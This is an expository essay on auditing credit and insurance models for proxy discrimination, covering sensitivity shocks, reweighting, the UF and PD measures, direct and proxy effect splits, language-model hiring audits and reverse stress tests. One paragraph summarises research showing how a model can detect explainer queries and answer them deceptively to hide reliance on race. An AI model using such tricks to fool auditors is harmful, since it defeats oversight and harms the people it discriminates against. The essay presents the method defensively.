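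The smoothing makes the mathematics work, but the result still depends on the codes. Suppose 40 percent of customers are men and men cost 1 more than women on average. The sensitivity of the expected cost is the average code multiplied by the change in cost per unit of code:

| Code for women | Code for men | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 |

The customers are the same in all these rows. Auditors could still compare two models under the same coding, but the number means little on its own. With several ethnic groups, someone would also have to choose an order for the groups. Miao and Pesenti hold all other inputs fixed, so their sensitivity would be zero for any unaware model. They leave indirect discrimination to later work.

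### Applicants who do not exist

Auditors often use a simpler method and vary the inputs independently. They might shuffle the income column, leave the other columns unchanged, and measure how the scores change. This requires no data on the protected attribute and no estimate of the correlations, but it creates combinations of inputs that no real applicant has. Shuffling the column for length of credit history, for example, may give a 22-year-old a 25-year credit history.

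The lender's two inputs show how quickly this happens. About one applicant in 400 is at least as unusual as one whose income and savings are both three standard deviations above average. If the savings are instead three standard deviations below average, each value alone is as common as before, but the figure for the combination falls to about one in 66 million.

A model's output for such an imaginary applicant depends almost entirely on the type of model. A linear model extends its slopes indefinitely, while a decision tree returns the value for whichever group of training cases its rules assign the applicant to. Two models could agree on every real applicant and still give opposite scores to the imaginary one. If the auditor averages over many imaginary applicants, the result partly measures how the model extrapolates, and that extrapolation harms nobody because nobody will apply with those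 inputs.

A dishonest developer can exploit unrealistic test inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how to deceive two popular tools that explain a model by querying it with altered inputs. They built a classifier that decided real cases by race alone, but used a second model to recognise the artificial queries and answered those using a harmless feature. The tools then often reported the harmless feature as the important one. An audit with realistic inputs is harder to evade this way, because the developer cannot change the answers to the queries without also changing decisions about similar real people.

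Correlated shocks produce more realistic applicants than independent shocks do, but the applicants will still be unrealistic if the auditor estimates the dependence between inputs badly or applies a shock so large that few real people are comparable.

### Reweighting real records

The auditor can avoid inventing people altogether by keeping every record as it is and changing only how much each one counts. To raise the average age, older applicants get more weight and younger ones less. Many sets of weights would do this, and the usual choice is the one that changes the distribution least, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Statisticians call this an entropic projection. Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues developed it as a way to explain models in *Explaining Machine Learning Models using Entropic Variable Projection* (2023).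 The weights have a simple form:

weight of record i ∝ exp(λ · zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the applicant's age. The auditor increases λ until the weighted average age reaches the target, then compares the model's weighted average output with its unweighted average output.

For jointly normal variables, reweighting gives the same answer as the conditional shock. If the weights raise the average age in the lender's data by 1, they also raise average income by 0.6, average savings by 0.3 and the average score by 1.5. The auditor gets these results without estimating any correlations or querying the model again. For other distributions the two methods can disagree, and reweighting has the advantage of using whatever dependence is in the data.

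Reweighting also works for categorical attributes, which need no numerical codes. To raise the share of women from 45 to 55 percent, the auditor multiplies each woman's weight by 1.22 and each man's by 0.82. The average output then changes by a tenth of the difference between the women's average and the men's. Miao and Pesenti use the same kind of exponential weights instead to find the closest distribution under which a price is insensitive to the protected attribute. They chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence partly because minimizing it never puts weight on a category that does not occur.

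The auditor can also stress the model's output and measure how the distribution of each input changes, as *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021) does. If the lender's auditor reweighted applicants so that their average score rose by one standard deviation, their average age would rise by 0.57 standard deviations.

Using only real records limits the size of the shock an auditor can apply, because larger shocks make the weights more unequal, and a few records then dominate the average. With 10,000 applicants and normally distributed ages, a shock of one standard deviation leaves the precision of about 3,700 equally weighted records. Two standard deviations leave about 180, and three leave roughly one. Bank supervisors routinely use shocks of that size, but an auditor would need a fitted model of the dependence between variables to apply one.

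Reweighting can also change an association instead of an average. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to medical models that read brain and heart signals. It examines data provenance, meaning the equipment and methods used to record a signal, rather than protected attributes. If one hospital treats sicker patients and owns a particular device, a model may learn to recognise the device instead of the disease.

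They reweight a set of held-out records so that the association between device and diagnosis reverses, while the overall share of each device and each diagnosis stays fixed. The table applies the idea to a lender, using invented figures.

| | Share of records | Share after reversal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, repaid | 35% | 15% | 0.43 |
| Older, defaulted | 15% | 35% | 2.33 |
| Younger, repaid | 15% | 35% | 2.33 |
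| Younger, defaulted | 35% | 15% | 0.43 |

Half the applicants are older and half repay, both before and after the reweighting. If the model scores people partly by signs of age, it should now do worse at separating those who repay from those who default. The method needs records for every combination of age group and repayment outcome that receives weight, so it fails if, for example, no older applicant in the data defaulted.

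A model's accuracy can fall for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore train a second classifier as a control, on data weighted so that device and diagnosis are unrelated, and count only how much further the first classifier's performance falls than the control's. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In brain recordings where they had built in the shortcut, the first classifier's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.22 when they reversed the association between device and diagnosis, while the control was unaffected.

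They then tried to remove the part of the model's internal representation that encodes the device. On real heart recordings, this eliminated 91 percent of one model's excess loss. They rejected the repair for a second model because it would also have removed useful medical information and lowered AUROC by 0.039. They found no reliance on the device for a pair of devices that had almost no association with the diagnosis.

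Mussabayeva and colleagues measured how easily the recording conditions could be read from each model's internal representation and compared this with the model's performance on new data. The relationship was negative in one dataset and positive in another. The amount of information available about an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how a model uses it, which matters for tests of proxy capacity such as the one Sharma proposes for lending.

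The control classifier is the hard part to transfer. Mussabayeva and colleagues trained both classifiers themselves on top of a fixed model. An outside auditor of a lender's finished model has only the lender's classifier and would need the training data to build a fair comparison.

### When the input is text

None of these methods applies directly to a language model that reads a CV or a loan application, because the text has no income column to change. The signals are in the wording, such as a name, college, club or dialect. Auditors have mostly changed one signal and kept the rest of the document the same, a design they took from older experiments in which researchers sent employers identical CVs under different names.

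In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan attached names associated with Black and white men and women to more than 500 real CVs, and had three language models rank the CVs against job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1 percent of tests and female-associated names in 11.1 percent.

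Karvonen and Marks got the opposite result a year later, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview candidates. With simple prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, interview rates differed little between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent, the rates differed by up to 12 percent. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They also responded to subtler cues such as college affiliation, and their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

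In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants for the same chance of approval. Instructing the models to be unbiased eliminated the approval gap. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped working in realistic settings, so it would be unwise to rely on them without testing them in the lender's own system. The mortgage study also told the models the applicant's race outright, so it tested direct use of race rather than reliance on proxies.

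Dialect is a proxy for race in text that never mentions race. For *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.1 percent for speakers of standard American English, even though the text had no bearing on guilt.

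Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the direction of the bias differed between audits, so the figures are weak evidence about a system in use in late 2026. The audit design is more durable, but like a test that moves one input at a time, it changes one part of the text and holds the rest fixed. A real applicant's name, college, address and way of writing tend to go together. A CV in which only the name has been changed may therefore be unusual, and a model that responds to race only when several cues appear together could pass every test that changes a single cue.

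A correlated shock would change all the signals together, in the combinations that occur in real applications. An auditor could have another language model rewrite the application, but the rewrite may also make it more fluent or drop a qualification, and the audit would then measure the effect of those changes too. Reweighting real applications avoids rewriting, but it requires applicants' self-reported race or a decent estimate of it, and enough documents from every group.

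## Telling proxy reliance from legitimate risk differences

The invented lender's score rises by 1.5 when age rises by one standard deviation in both populations A and B. In A, the whole rise is legitimate, because older applicants have more income and savings, which predict better repayment. In B, part of the rise is proxy reliance. No correlated shock can distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in data that the shock doesn't use.

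### One score, two explanations

The lender's model does not take age as an input, but income carries information about it. With the lender's correlations, the best estimate of an applicant's age is

E[Z | X1, X2] = 0.6·X1

Savings drop out of the formula because their correlation of 0.3 with age is exactly what their link with income would produce (0.6 × 0.5). Once the lender knows income, savings add no information about age.

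In population B, repayment averages 1.4·X1 + X2 + Z. If the lender fits a model without age, the estimate of age takes its place:

1.4·X1 + X2 + 0.6·X1 = 2·X1 + X2

So 0.6 of income's coefficient of 2 stands in for age. When the auditor raises age by 1, income rises by 0.6, and this part of the coefficient adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the score. The other 1.14 of the 1.5 increase comes from how income and savings themselves predict repayment, as the entire increase does in population A.

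The result of a correlated shock depends only on the model and the joint distribution of its inputs and the protected attribute. Populations A and B share both, so the result is the same in each, whatever the method or size of the shock. In *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) make the same point about fairness measures that use only a model's inputs and prices. These measures cannot capture proxy discrimination because it depends on how the insurer derived the prices.

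*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples similar to the lender's two populations. Both have the same policyholders, with women aged 35 on average and men 45. In the first, average health costs depend only on age, so pricing by age involves no proxy discrimination. In the second, women aged 20 to 40 cost more and men of every age cost less, so a price based on age partly reflects a guess about gender. However, the fitted prices differ between these examples, while the lender's score is identical in A and B.

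The regression test that Huang and Hooker applied to Illinois car insurers has the same limitation, because it uses insurers' quoted prices rather than customers' claims. An auditor who regresses the lender's score on income and savings gets coefficients of 2 and 1. Adding age changes neither coefficient in A or B, because income and savings already explain the score completely, so the test would clear the lender in both populations.

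If the auditor has data on savings but not on income, adding age lowers the coefficient on savings from 2 to 1.70. This 15 percent shift is above the 10 percent that Huang and Hooker treat as large enough to matter, so the test would now flag the lender in both populations, including the one with no proxy reliance.

Repayment records do separate them:

| Effect of raising age by 1 | Population A | Population B |
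|---|---|---|
| Average score | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Average repayment | +1.5 | +2.14 |
| Average repayment at the same income and savings | 0 | +1 |

Running the same regressions on repayment instead of the score also works if the auditor has all the model's inputs. In A, income's coefficient stays at 2 when the auditor adds age to the regression. In B, it falls to 1.4 because 0.6 of the original coefficient stood in for age. An audit for proxy reliance therefore needs the model and records that link each person's inputs, protected attribute and eventual repayment.

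### A measure of disparity and a measure of proxy reliance

The 2026 paper by Lindholm and colleagues uses one measure for each problem. UF is the share of the variance of a model's output that the protected attribute explains. For a model f and an attribute D,

UF = Var(E[f | D]) / Var(f)

The numerator measures how far apart the groups' average outputs are. UF is zero when all groups have the same average and one when a person's group completely determines the output. For the lender, E[f | Z] = 1.5·Z, which has a variance of 2.25, and the variance of the score is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, so UF is 2.25/7 ≈ 0.32. It is the same in both populations because the formula doesn't include outcomes.

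PD measures the distance between a model's output and the nearest output that is free of proxy reliance, so it needs a definition of such outputs. The starting point is the discrimination-free prediction, the general form of the recalculated rates for smokers:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x,d) · P*(d)

μ(x,d) is again the average outcome among people with inputs x and attribute d. The weights P*(d) do not depend on a person's inputs. They could be each group's share of the whole population. The discrimination-free score is 1.4·X1 + X2 in population B and the lender's own score in population A.

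Charging everyone the same price cannot involve proxies either, and nor can a mixture of a flat price and a discrimination-free one. The paper therefore admits every output of the form c + Σ v_d · μ(x,d), where c is any constant and the weights v_d are at least zero and add up to no more than 1. PD is the smallest average squared distance to any of these, as a share of the output's variance:

PD = min over c and v of E[(f(X) − c − Σ v_d · μ(X,d))²] / Var(f(X))

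The paper defines PD for categorical attributes. For age, the sum becomes an integral over all ages, and the rest of the calculation is the same. In population A, the score is admissible, so PD = 0. In population B, every admissible score is a constant plus s·(1.4·X1 + X2), with s between 0 and 1. The nearest one has s = 1 and differs from the score by 0.6·X1. This difference has a variance of 0.36, so PD = 0.36/7 = 0.051.

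PD is a ratio of variances, so its square root is easier to interpret. In B the square root is 0.23, so the typical gap between an applicant's score and the nearest admissible score is about 23 percent of the scores' standard deviation.

Applicants whose income is one standard deviation below average score 0.6 lower than they would under the discrimination-free score, whatever their age. Older applicants with low incomes are marked down because low income usually goes with youth, even though their age predicts better repayment.

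Without the limit on the weights in this example, the nearest score in B would have s = 1.26, and PD would fall from 0.051 to 0.009. Lindholm and colleagues justify the limit using a case with a single input. The unaware price there is 0.5 + 2X, of which one X reflects a guess about the protected attribute, and PD is 0.25. If an insurer charges 3X instead, it relies more heavily on the proxy without gaining accuracy, and PD rises to 0.44. If the weights could add up to more than 1, both prices would be admissible.

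However, the limit makes PD less sensitive to proxy reliance that lowers income's coefficient than to proxy reliance that raises it. Suppose age counted against repayment, so that Y = 2.6·X1 + X2 − Z + noise. The lender would arrive at the same score, but the guess about age would now lower income's coefficient by 0.6 instead of raising it. That is just as much proxy reliance as in B, but PD is only 0.004, because an admissible score with weights that add up to 0.82 comes very close to the lender's score. The paper mentions a stricter version for unaware models, in which c is zero and the weights must add up to exactly 1. Under those rules PD is 0.051 in both cases, so an auditor who knows the model is a well-fitted unaware one should use them. The looser version suits a model of unknown origin, which outside auditors face more often.

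Removing proxy reliance barely narrows the gap between old and young. If the lender in B switched to the discrimination-free score, PD would fall to zero, but UF would fall only from 0.32 to 0.30. Removing proxy reliance can even widen the gap between groups. In the 2024 paper's health example, Lindholm and colleagues varied how strongly age and gender were correlated. When the correlation was high, women's and men's average premiums differed more under the discrimination-free price than under the unaware price.

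The switch also reduces accuracy. In the same example, the mean squared error was 100 for the price that used gender, 197 for the unaware price and 218 for the discrimination-free price. In population B, the lender's mean squared error would rise by 0.36.

Miao and Pesenti propose a different fair price, which they call discrimination-insensitive. In their example, it also lies mostly between the expected costs of women and men, but as a customer's riskiness increases, it moves towards the cost of men, the riskier group, and then exceeds it. The weights on the two groups therefore change with a permitted input, which the discrimination-free price does not allow, so a price that passes one of these tests may well fail the other.

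### Ethnicity in a motor insurance portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues tested UF and PD on real comprehensive motor policies from a large multinational insurer, dating from around 2000. The data cover 165,511 years of exposure and 41,608 claims. The insurer had recorded each policyholder's ethnicity when it wrote the policy, but did not use it for pricing. To protect the insurer, the researchers replaced the five ethnic groups with random code numbers and hid the names of all inputs except age.

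Four of the groups made between 23 and 26 claims per 100 years of exposure. Group 1, with about 9 percent of the exposure, made 36. The researchers estimated claim rates with a neural network and compared three prices:

| Price | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Unaware | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Leaving ethnicity out reduced the disparity, and removing proxy reliance reduced it by another sixth. Most of the disparity remained because the groups differ in characteristics that predict claims for reasons other than ethnicity.

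The square root of a PD of 0.00277 is 0.053, so the typical gap is about 5 percent of the prices' standard deviation. Lindholm and colleagues concluded that this PD was substantial, based on a comparison with deliberately distorted models. The portfolio average also doesn't show which drivers are most affected. PD was highest in group 1, with a sharp peak among drivers aged about 20. The largest individual gaps reached 0.06 claims a year, compared with an average claim rate of 0.25.

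To find the inputs responsible, the researchers calculated how much each input contributed to the variance in the gap between each price and the nearest admissible price. They used several methods, including Shapley values, which divide a total among inputs that work in combination. An input identified only as number 17 ranked highest, while age had a moderate effect. Two inputs had negative Shapley values, meaning they reduced proxy reliance.

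Input 17 works so well as a proxy because group 1 is overrepresented at one of its five levels. In the paper's figures, 17 percent of group 1 are at level 3, compared with between 0.6 and 1.8 percent of the other groups. Weighting these percentages by exposure suggests that group 1 makes up about two-thirds of the people at level 3, although it is only 9 percent of the portfolio. An insurer that prices level 3 by its past claims is therefore basing the price largely on group 1's claims.

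This is good evidence that the method can locate a problem when researchers do not know beforehand which inputs matter. It is weaker evidence of how common proxy reliance is. The data are confidential and more than twenty years old, and the results depend on how well the network estimated claim rates for small groups. Few insurers or lenders hold ethnicity records of this quality.

### Splitting an input's effect

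PD gives one number for a whole model. Abootalebi and colleagues split the effect of each input into a direct part and a proxy part. They take the expected outcomes of people with inputs x, but average them over the protected attribute as if those people had inputs x′:

ν(x, x′) = Σ μ(x,d) · P(d|x′)

When x′ equals x, this is the ordinary unaware prediction. Changing an input only in x changes the expected outcomes and leaves the guess about the attribute alone, which gives the direct effect (DE). Changing it only in x′ changes nothing but the guess, which gives the proxy effect (PE). For input i,

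DEᵢ(x) = Σ ∂μ(x,d)/∂xᵢ · P(d|x)

PEᵢ(x) = Σ μ(x,d) · ∂P(d|x)/∂xᵢ

The two effects add up to the slope of the unaware prediction. With only two groups, coded 0 and 1, the proxy effect simplifies to

PEᵢ(x) = ∂P(1|x)/∂xᵢ · [μ(x,1) − μ(x,0)]

The two factors match the two conditions for proxy reliance, so the effect is zero if either condition is missing. For a continuous attribute such as age, the proxy effect is the average of how much the outcome changes with the attribute, multiplied by how much the attribute changes with the input. In population B that is 1 × 0.6 for income:

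| | Income, direct | Income, proxy | Savings, direct | Savings, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Population B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The zero for savings in B is useful because an auditor who looked for suspicious inputs by correlation would probably flag savings, which are correlated with age and have a large weight in the score. In the previous section, 0.3 of the correlated shock's 1.5 also came from savings. That 0.3 correctly described how the score moves with age, but none of it is proxy reliance.

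Abootalebi and colleagues tested the split on two insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The first has 100,000 motor policies from a public pricing competition. For the same inputs, women's expected damage costs were about 33 percent lower than men's. The proportion of women fell slowly with age, so age acted partly as a proxy for gender and raised older policyholders' prices a little. This proxy effect was present at every age but was much smaller than the direct effect of age.

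The second dataset describes about 172,600 European policyholders through eleven inputs, all categorical. A category has no slope, so the researchers converted the categories into continuous coordinates and added up the direct and proxy effects along a straight line from one profile to another. They changed one category at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct effect was 9.6 percent of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24 percent. Women had 7.7 percent more claims than men with the same inputs, but the inputs predicted gender only weakly, and the model that guessed gender was right 58 percent of the time.

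In this portfolio, some proxy effects made prices more equal. One category of the input X4 was associated with far fewer claims and a higher proportion of women. Its direct effect lowered the price, while its proxy effect, from guessing that the customer was a woman, raised it slightly. A test of disparity would count this in the model's favor, and the looser version of PD could largely miss it, as it did in the example where age counted against repayment. The direct and proxy effects, measured separately, show whether each raised or lowered the price.

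The ethnicity study shows that the weak results for gender don't carry over to other attributes. The split also describes the unaware prediction that the auditor reconstructs from outcome data, and a lender's real score can differ from that prediction if the lender fitted it badly or adjusted it for commercial reasons. In that case PD is safer because it applies to any score.

Because proxy effects were so small in the motor data, Abootalebi and colleagues ran what they call a dependence stress test. They reassigned the policyholders' genders to make the link between gender and age about ten times as steep, then simulated new claims and refitted the models. Proxy effects became about ten times as large, although the direct effect still dominated.

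Of these methods, the one that changes the correlations themselves comes closest to a bank stress test that can detect proxy reliance. It works much as a scenario designer does when blending a correlation matrix from a calm period with one from a crisis. The definition of proxy discrimination in the 2024 paper by Lindholm and colleagues rests on the same idea. Under that definition, a pricing method avoids proxy discrimination if it gives the same prices in two portfolios that differ only in how inputs and groups are associated. Both portfolios have the same mix of inputs, the same mix of groups and the same outcomes for every combination of input and group.

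An auditor could apply this to the lender by making age independent of income and savings and then refitting the model. The score would stay at 2·X1 + X2 in population A but become 1.4·X1 + X2 in population B. The test works because refitting uses data on repayment by age. If the auditor changed the correlations but kept the old score, A and B would again give identical results.

### Rival definitions of a proxy

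All these calculations assume a particular view of what is wrong with a proxy, which not everyone shares. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared the definitions in earlier research and found that they conflict in quite simple cases.

The most common definition of a proxy is statistical: any input correlated with the protected attribute. This is easy to apply but too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is correlated with race. A doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race. The result can also depend on which population the auditor examines, since an input might be correlated with race in the United States as a whole, uncorrelated in Georgia and correlated again in Atlanta.

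*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives a causal definition of a proxy as a variable that the protected attribute influences, directly or through other variables, and that "we choose to label as a proxy". Under this definition, a model discriminates by proxy if intervening to change that variable would change the model's output. The labelling makes explicit a moral judgement that other definitions leave hidden. But it also largely determines the answer before anyone looks at the data, and requiring the attribute to influence the proxy excludes some obvious cases. Tschantz describes an employer who avoids workers with high healthcare costs by hiring only people willing to collect shopping carts. Health affects both healthcare costs and willingness to collect carts, but neither of these causes the other.

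According to Tschantz, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz count the use of an input as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link with the protected group. Suppose an insurer finds that membership in a certain Facebook group predicts cancer claims. If membership stops predicting claims once the model includes genetic predisposition, it was a proxy for genetics. Prince and Schwarcz also want a causal link between the attribute and the outcome. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, they treat the use of an input that is merely correlated with a protected attribute as indirect discrimination in general.

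These definitions give different verdicts on the lender's use of income:

| Definition | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Income is correlated with age | Proxy | Proxy |
| Causal, if the auditor labels income a proxy | Proxy discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
| Prince and Schwarcz | None | Proxy discrimination, if age affects repayment causally |
| PD above zero | None | Proxy reliance |

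The 2024 paper by Lindholm and colleagues makes no causal assumptions, because correlations in an insurance portfolio often come from the mix of customers the insurer happens to attract and because insurers seldom know the true causes. This choice is sensible for an audit, since an applicant who loses 0.6 points because low income suggests youth loses them whether or not age causes default.

Tschantz doubts that this kind of research can succeed, because he thinks "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related concerns. He argues that any attempt to define and eliminate it must either adopt an artificially narrow meaning or prohibit almost all classification. PD is narrow. It ignores the harm a lender does by relying on income in a society where young people earn less, and an auditor concerned with that harm can use UF instead. But a narrow measure that distinguishes A from B is more useful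 to an auditor than a broad one that flags both.

A more practical weakness is that the strongest proxies are the hardest to confirm, because the data may not separate a very good proxy from the attribute it stands for. Tschantz points out that if two variables predict an outcome equally well, some fitting methods split the weight evenly between them, while others choose one almost arbitrarily. If age and income have a correlation of 0.6, the uncertainty about age's effect on repayment is 1.25 times what it would be with no correlation. If the correlation is 0.99, the uncertainty is about seven times what it would be with no correlation, because hardly any applicants are old and poor or young and rich.

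### When the outcome data are biased

Errors in outcome data carry over into any audit that relies on them. Tschantz describes a parole board that wants to predict which prisoners will commit another crime. Its records show only who was convicted again, but the police don't catch every offender and courts sometimes convict innocent people. If the police watch one ethnic group more closely, that group will have more convictions for the same behaviour. A model that predicts convictions accurately would then look justified in an audit based on those records.

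How much this weakens a proxy audit depends on how the bias enters the records. Suppose the lender's staff in population A give older borrowers more time before recording a missed payment, so that recorded repayment is 2·X1 + X2 + 0.5·Z. An unaware model fitted to these records gives income a coefficient of 2.3. PD is 0.010 and the proxy effect of income is 0.3, so the audit detects that income is a proxy for age, but it cannot show that the staff created the difference.

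The audit detects none of the bias that works through a permitted input. Suppose true repayment is 1.4·X1 + X2, but the staff are lenient with high earners of any age, so the records show 2·X1 + X2. Age makes no difference once income and savings are fixed, so PD is zero. But an applicant whose income is one standard deviation below average loses 0.6 points, the same as in population B, and young applicants lose points more often than old ones.

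Lenders also never learn how rejected applicants would have repaid. If the lender decided on income and savings alone, it can still use the accepted applicants to measure correctly how repayment varies with age at a given income and savings, but only above the cut-off. If loan officers also used their own impressions, the accepted young applicants may be unusually reliable, which would make the comparison with older ones wrong.

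An auditor can ignore outcomes and judge a model by UF alone. This makes sense when the records are too poor to trust, but the auditor must then treat A and B as equally suspect. It is usually better to choose an outcome that the lender's staff cannot influence, such as payments received rather than a decision to declare a default. The auditor can also calculate how much bias would change the verdict. For the lender in population A, 30 percent of income's weight would have to come from biased records before low earners lost as much as they do in B. Someone who knows how the lender collects its debts can judge whether that is likely.

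The dispute over car insurance in Illinois shows how much can depend on the outcome data. In Huang and Hooker's data, average quotes were 35.5 percent higher in zip codes where most residents belong to minorities, but the state's measure of insurance losses was only 11.6 percent higher. After adjusting for that measure and for location in Chicago, they found that drivers in these zip codes still paid between $34 and $158 more a year, depending on the insurer. The industry had already objected to this kind of comparison, arguing that losses averaged over all insurers are a poor guide to any one insurer's risks. Huang and Hooker list this among the limitations of their data, along with the mismatch in dates between the losses (2012–14) and the quotes (2017). Each insurer's own claims records could settle much of the dispute, but the public dataset does not contain them.

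## Searching for the worst plausible case

Somebody chose each of the scenarios discussed so far. The Fed chose a 10 percent unemployment rate, and the lender's auditor chose to raise age by one standard deviation. A chosen scenario can miss the combination of changes that does the most harm, so risk managers also search for scenarios. They either limit how unusual a scenario may be and have a computer find the worst one, or specify a bad outcome and have it find the most plausible scenario that leads to it. Auditors have similar searches for proxies, although these search a model's inputs rather than scenarios.

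### The worst scenario within a given distance

The usual measure of how unusual a scenario is, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of correlations. For a scenario r, with averages μ and covariance matrix Σ,

Maha(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

This distance is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and the average. Of the two unusual applicants described earlier, the one whose income and savings are both three standard deviations above average is at distance 3.5. The one with the same income but savings three standard deviations below average is at distance 6.

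For jointly normal variables, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, so any distance converts into a probability. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) uses this probability to check a portfolio manager's scenarios and suggests a milder version of any that are too unlikely.

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) searches all scenarios within a distance k for the one with the lowest expected profit. Its example is a portfolio of 100 one-year loans worth 10,000 euros each, denominated in either euros or Swiss francs. Profits depend on GDP, two interest rates and the exchange rate.

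A stress tester might choose a 3 percent fall in GDP and set the other variables to their means conditional on that fall. Breuer and colleagues proved that this is the most plausible way to complete the scenario. The completed scenario lies at distance 5.42, and the table compares it with the worst scenario at the same distance.

| Expected profit in euros | No stress | GDP falls 3% | Worst case |
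|---|---|---|---|
| Franc loans, weaker borrowers | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |
| Franc loans, stronger borrowers | 15,999 | 15,870 | −95,591 |
| Euro loans, weaker borrowers | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| Euro loans, stronger borrowers | 16,000 | 15,811 | 15,626 |

The fall in GDP costs the bank 51 euros on the franc loans to weaker borrowers. In the worst case the franc rises sharply, borrowers owe more in euros than they can pay, and the bank loses almost 10 percent of the portfolio. That is more than the 8 percent in capital it has to hold against the loans.

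Breuer and colleagues also measured how much of the worst-case loss each variable would cause alone. For the weaker borrowers with franc loans, at distance 4, the exchange rate alone accounted for 65.3 percent of the loss, and the other variables' separate contributions added up to less than 1 percent. The remaining loss, about a third, arose only when the variables moved together.

The distance measure is the weak point, because a covariance matrix estimated from calm years makes a serious recession look almost impossible. If GDP were normally distributed, a fall of 5.42 standard deviations would occur about once in 30 million years. Euro-area GDP fell by more than 4 percent in 2009, the year the paper appeared.

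A risk manager can also search over the correlations. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) presents a method for finding the plausible correlations that most increase a portfolio's value at risk, a level that its losses should rarely exceed. An auditor could adapt this method to find the plausible correlations under which a refitted model would rely most on proxies. That would extend the dependence stress test of Abootalebi and colleagues, who chose the new correlation between gender and age themselves.

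### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test begins with the bad outcome. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, write it as a minimisation. With all variables measured from their averages, the bank finds the scenario s that solves

minimise sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s, subject to capital ratio(s) ≤ limit

The answer is the most likely scenario that breaches the limit. It is not the worst case, since many other scenarios would cost the bank more. Hurlin and colleagues recommend also listing the breaching scenarios that are nearly as likely, because these can be quite different crises. If an energy shock breaches the limit at distance 3.0 and a property crash at 3.1, a bank that reports only the energy shock omits a crisis that is nearly as likely.

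The European Central Bank ran a reverse stress test on 110 banks in 2026, and ECB Banking Supervision published the results on 31 July. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its common equity tier 1 ratio by at least 300 basis points, for example from 16 to 13 percent. According to *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, this target is somewhat harsher than past crises. In the years when an EU country's banking sector lost capital, the median fall was 225 to 250 basis points. Hurlin and colleagues intend their formula to match the 300-basis-point target, but it lowers the ratio by 3 percent of its value, from 16 to 15.5 percent.

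The banks came up with very different crises. About a quarter included a Middle East conflict with the Strait of Hormuz closed, and others described an escalation in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, or tension over Taiwan. Some scenarios were recessions, and others combined recession with inflation. Most of the damage came from bad loans or lower interest income.

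Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach 300 basis points. According to ECB Banking Supervision, a bank that needs an implausibly severe scenario may be low-risk, or its models may respond too little to the economy. An auditor would face the same ambiguity if only implausible applicants triggered a bad result. The lender's model might be sound, or the auditor might be measuring the wrong thing.

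The supervisors also found that some banks' sensitivities to the economy were unusually large or small, or had the wrong sign. For example, some loan losses fell under stress. The test will not change the supervisors' capital guidance, but weaknesses in a bank's governance could still affect its binding requirement.

This exercise was looser than the mathematical version. The ECB told banks to choose the scenario most relevant to them rather than the most likely one, so the results do not show how close any bank is to losing 300 basis points. They are better evidence of how well banks understand their own weaknesses, which was the purpose of the test.

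*Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) raises a deeper objection to searches based on correlations. A model can reproduce every observed correlation and still combine variables wrongly in extreme conditions. Deo instead makes observed records more extreme by multiplying the largest variable by a set factor and the smaller ones by less. With a factor of 2, a record of (10, 2) becomes (20, 2.7). In tests on two model financial networks, this produced severe scenarios even where other methods produced none. The method is less useful to an auditor because it creates applicants who don't exist.

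### The lender's most extreme applicants

For the invented lender, the search has an exact answer. The score is 2·X1 + X2 and its variance is 7, so the highest score within distance k is k·√7. Within distance 2, which covers 86 percent of applicants, that is

2·√7 = 5.29

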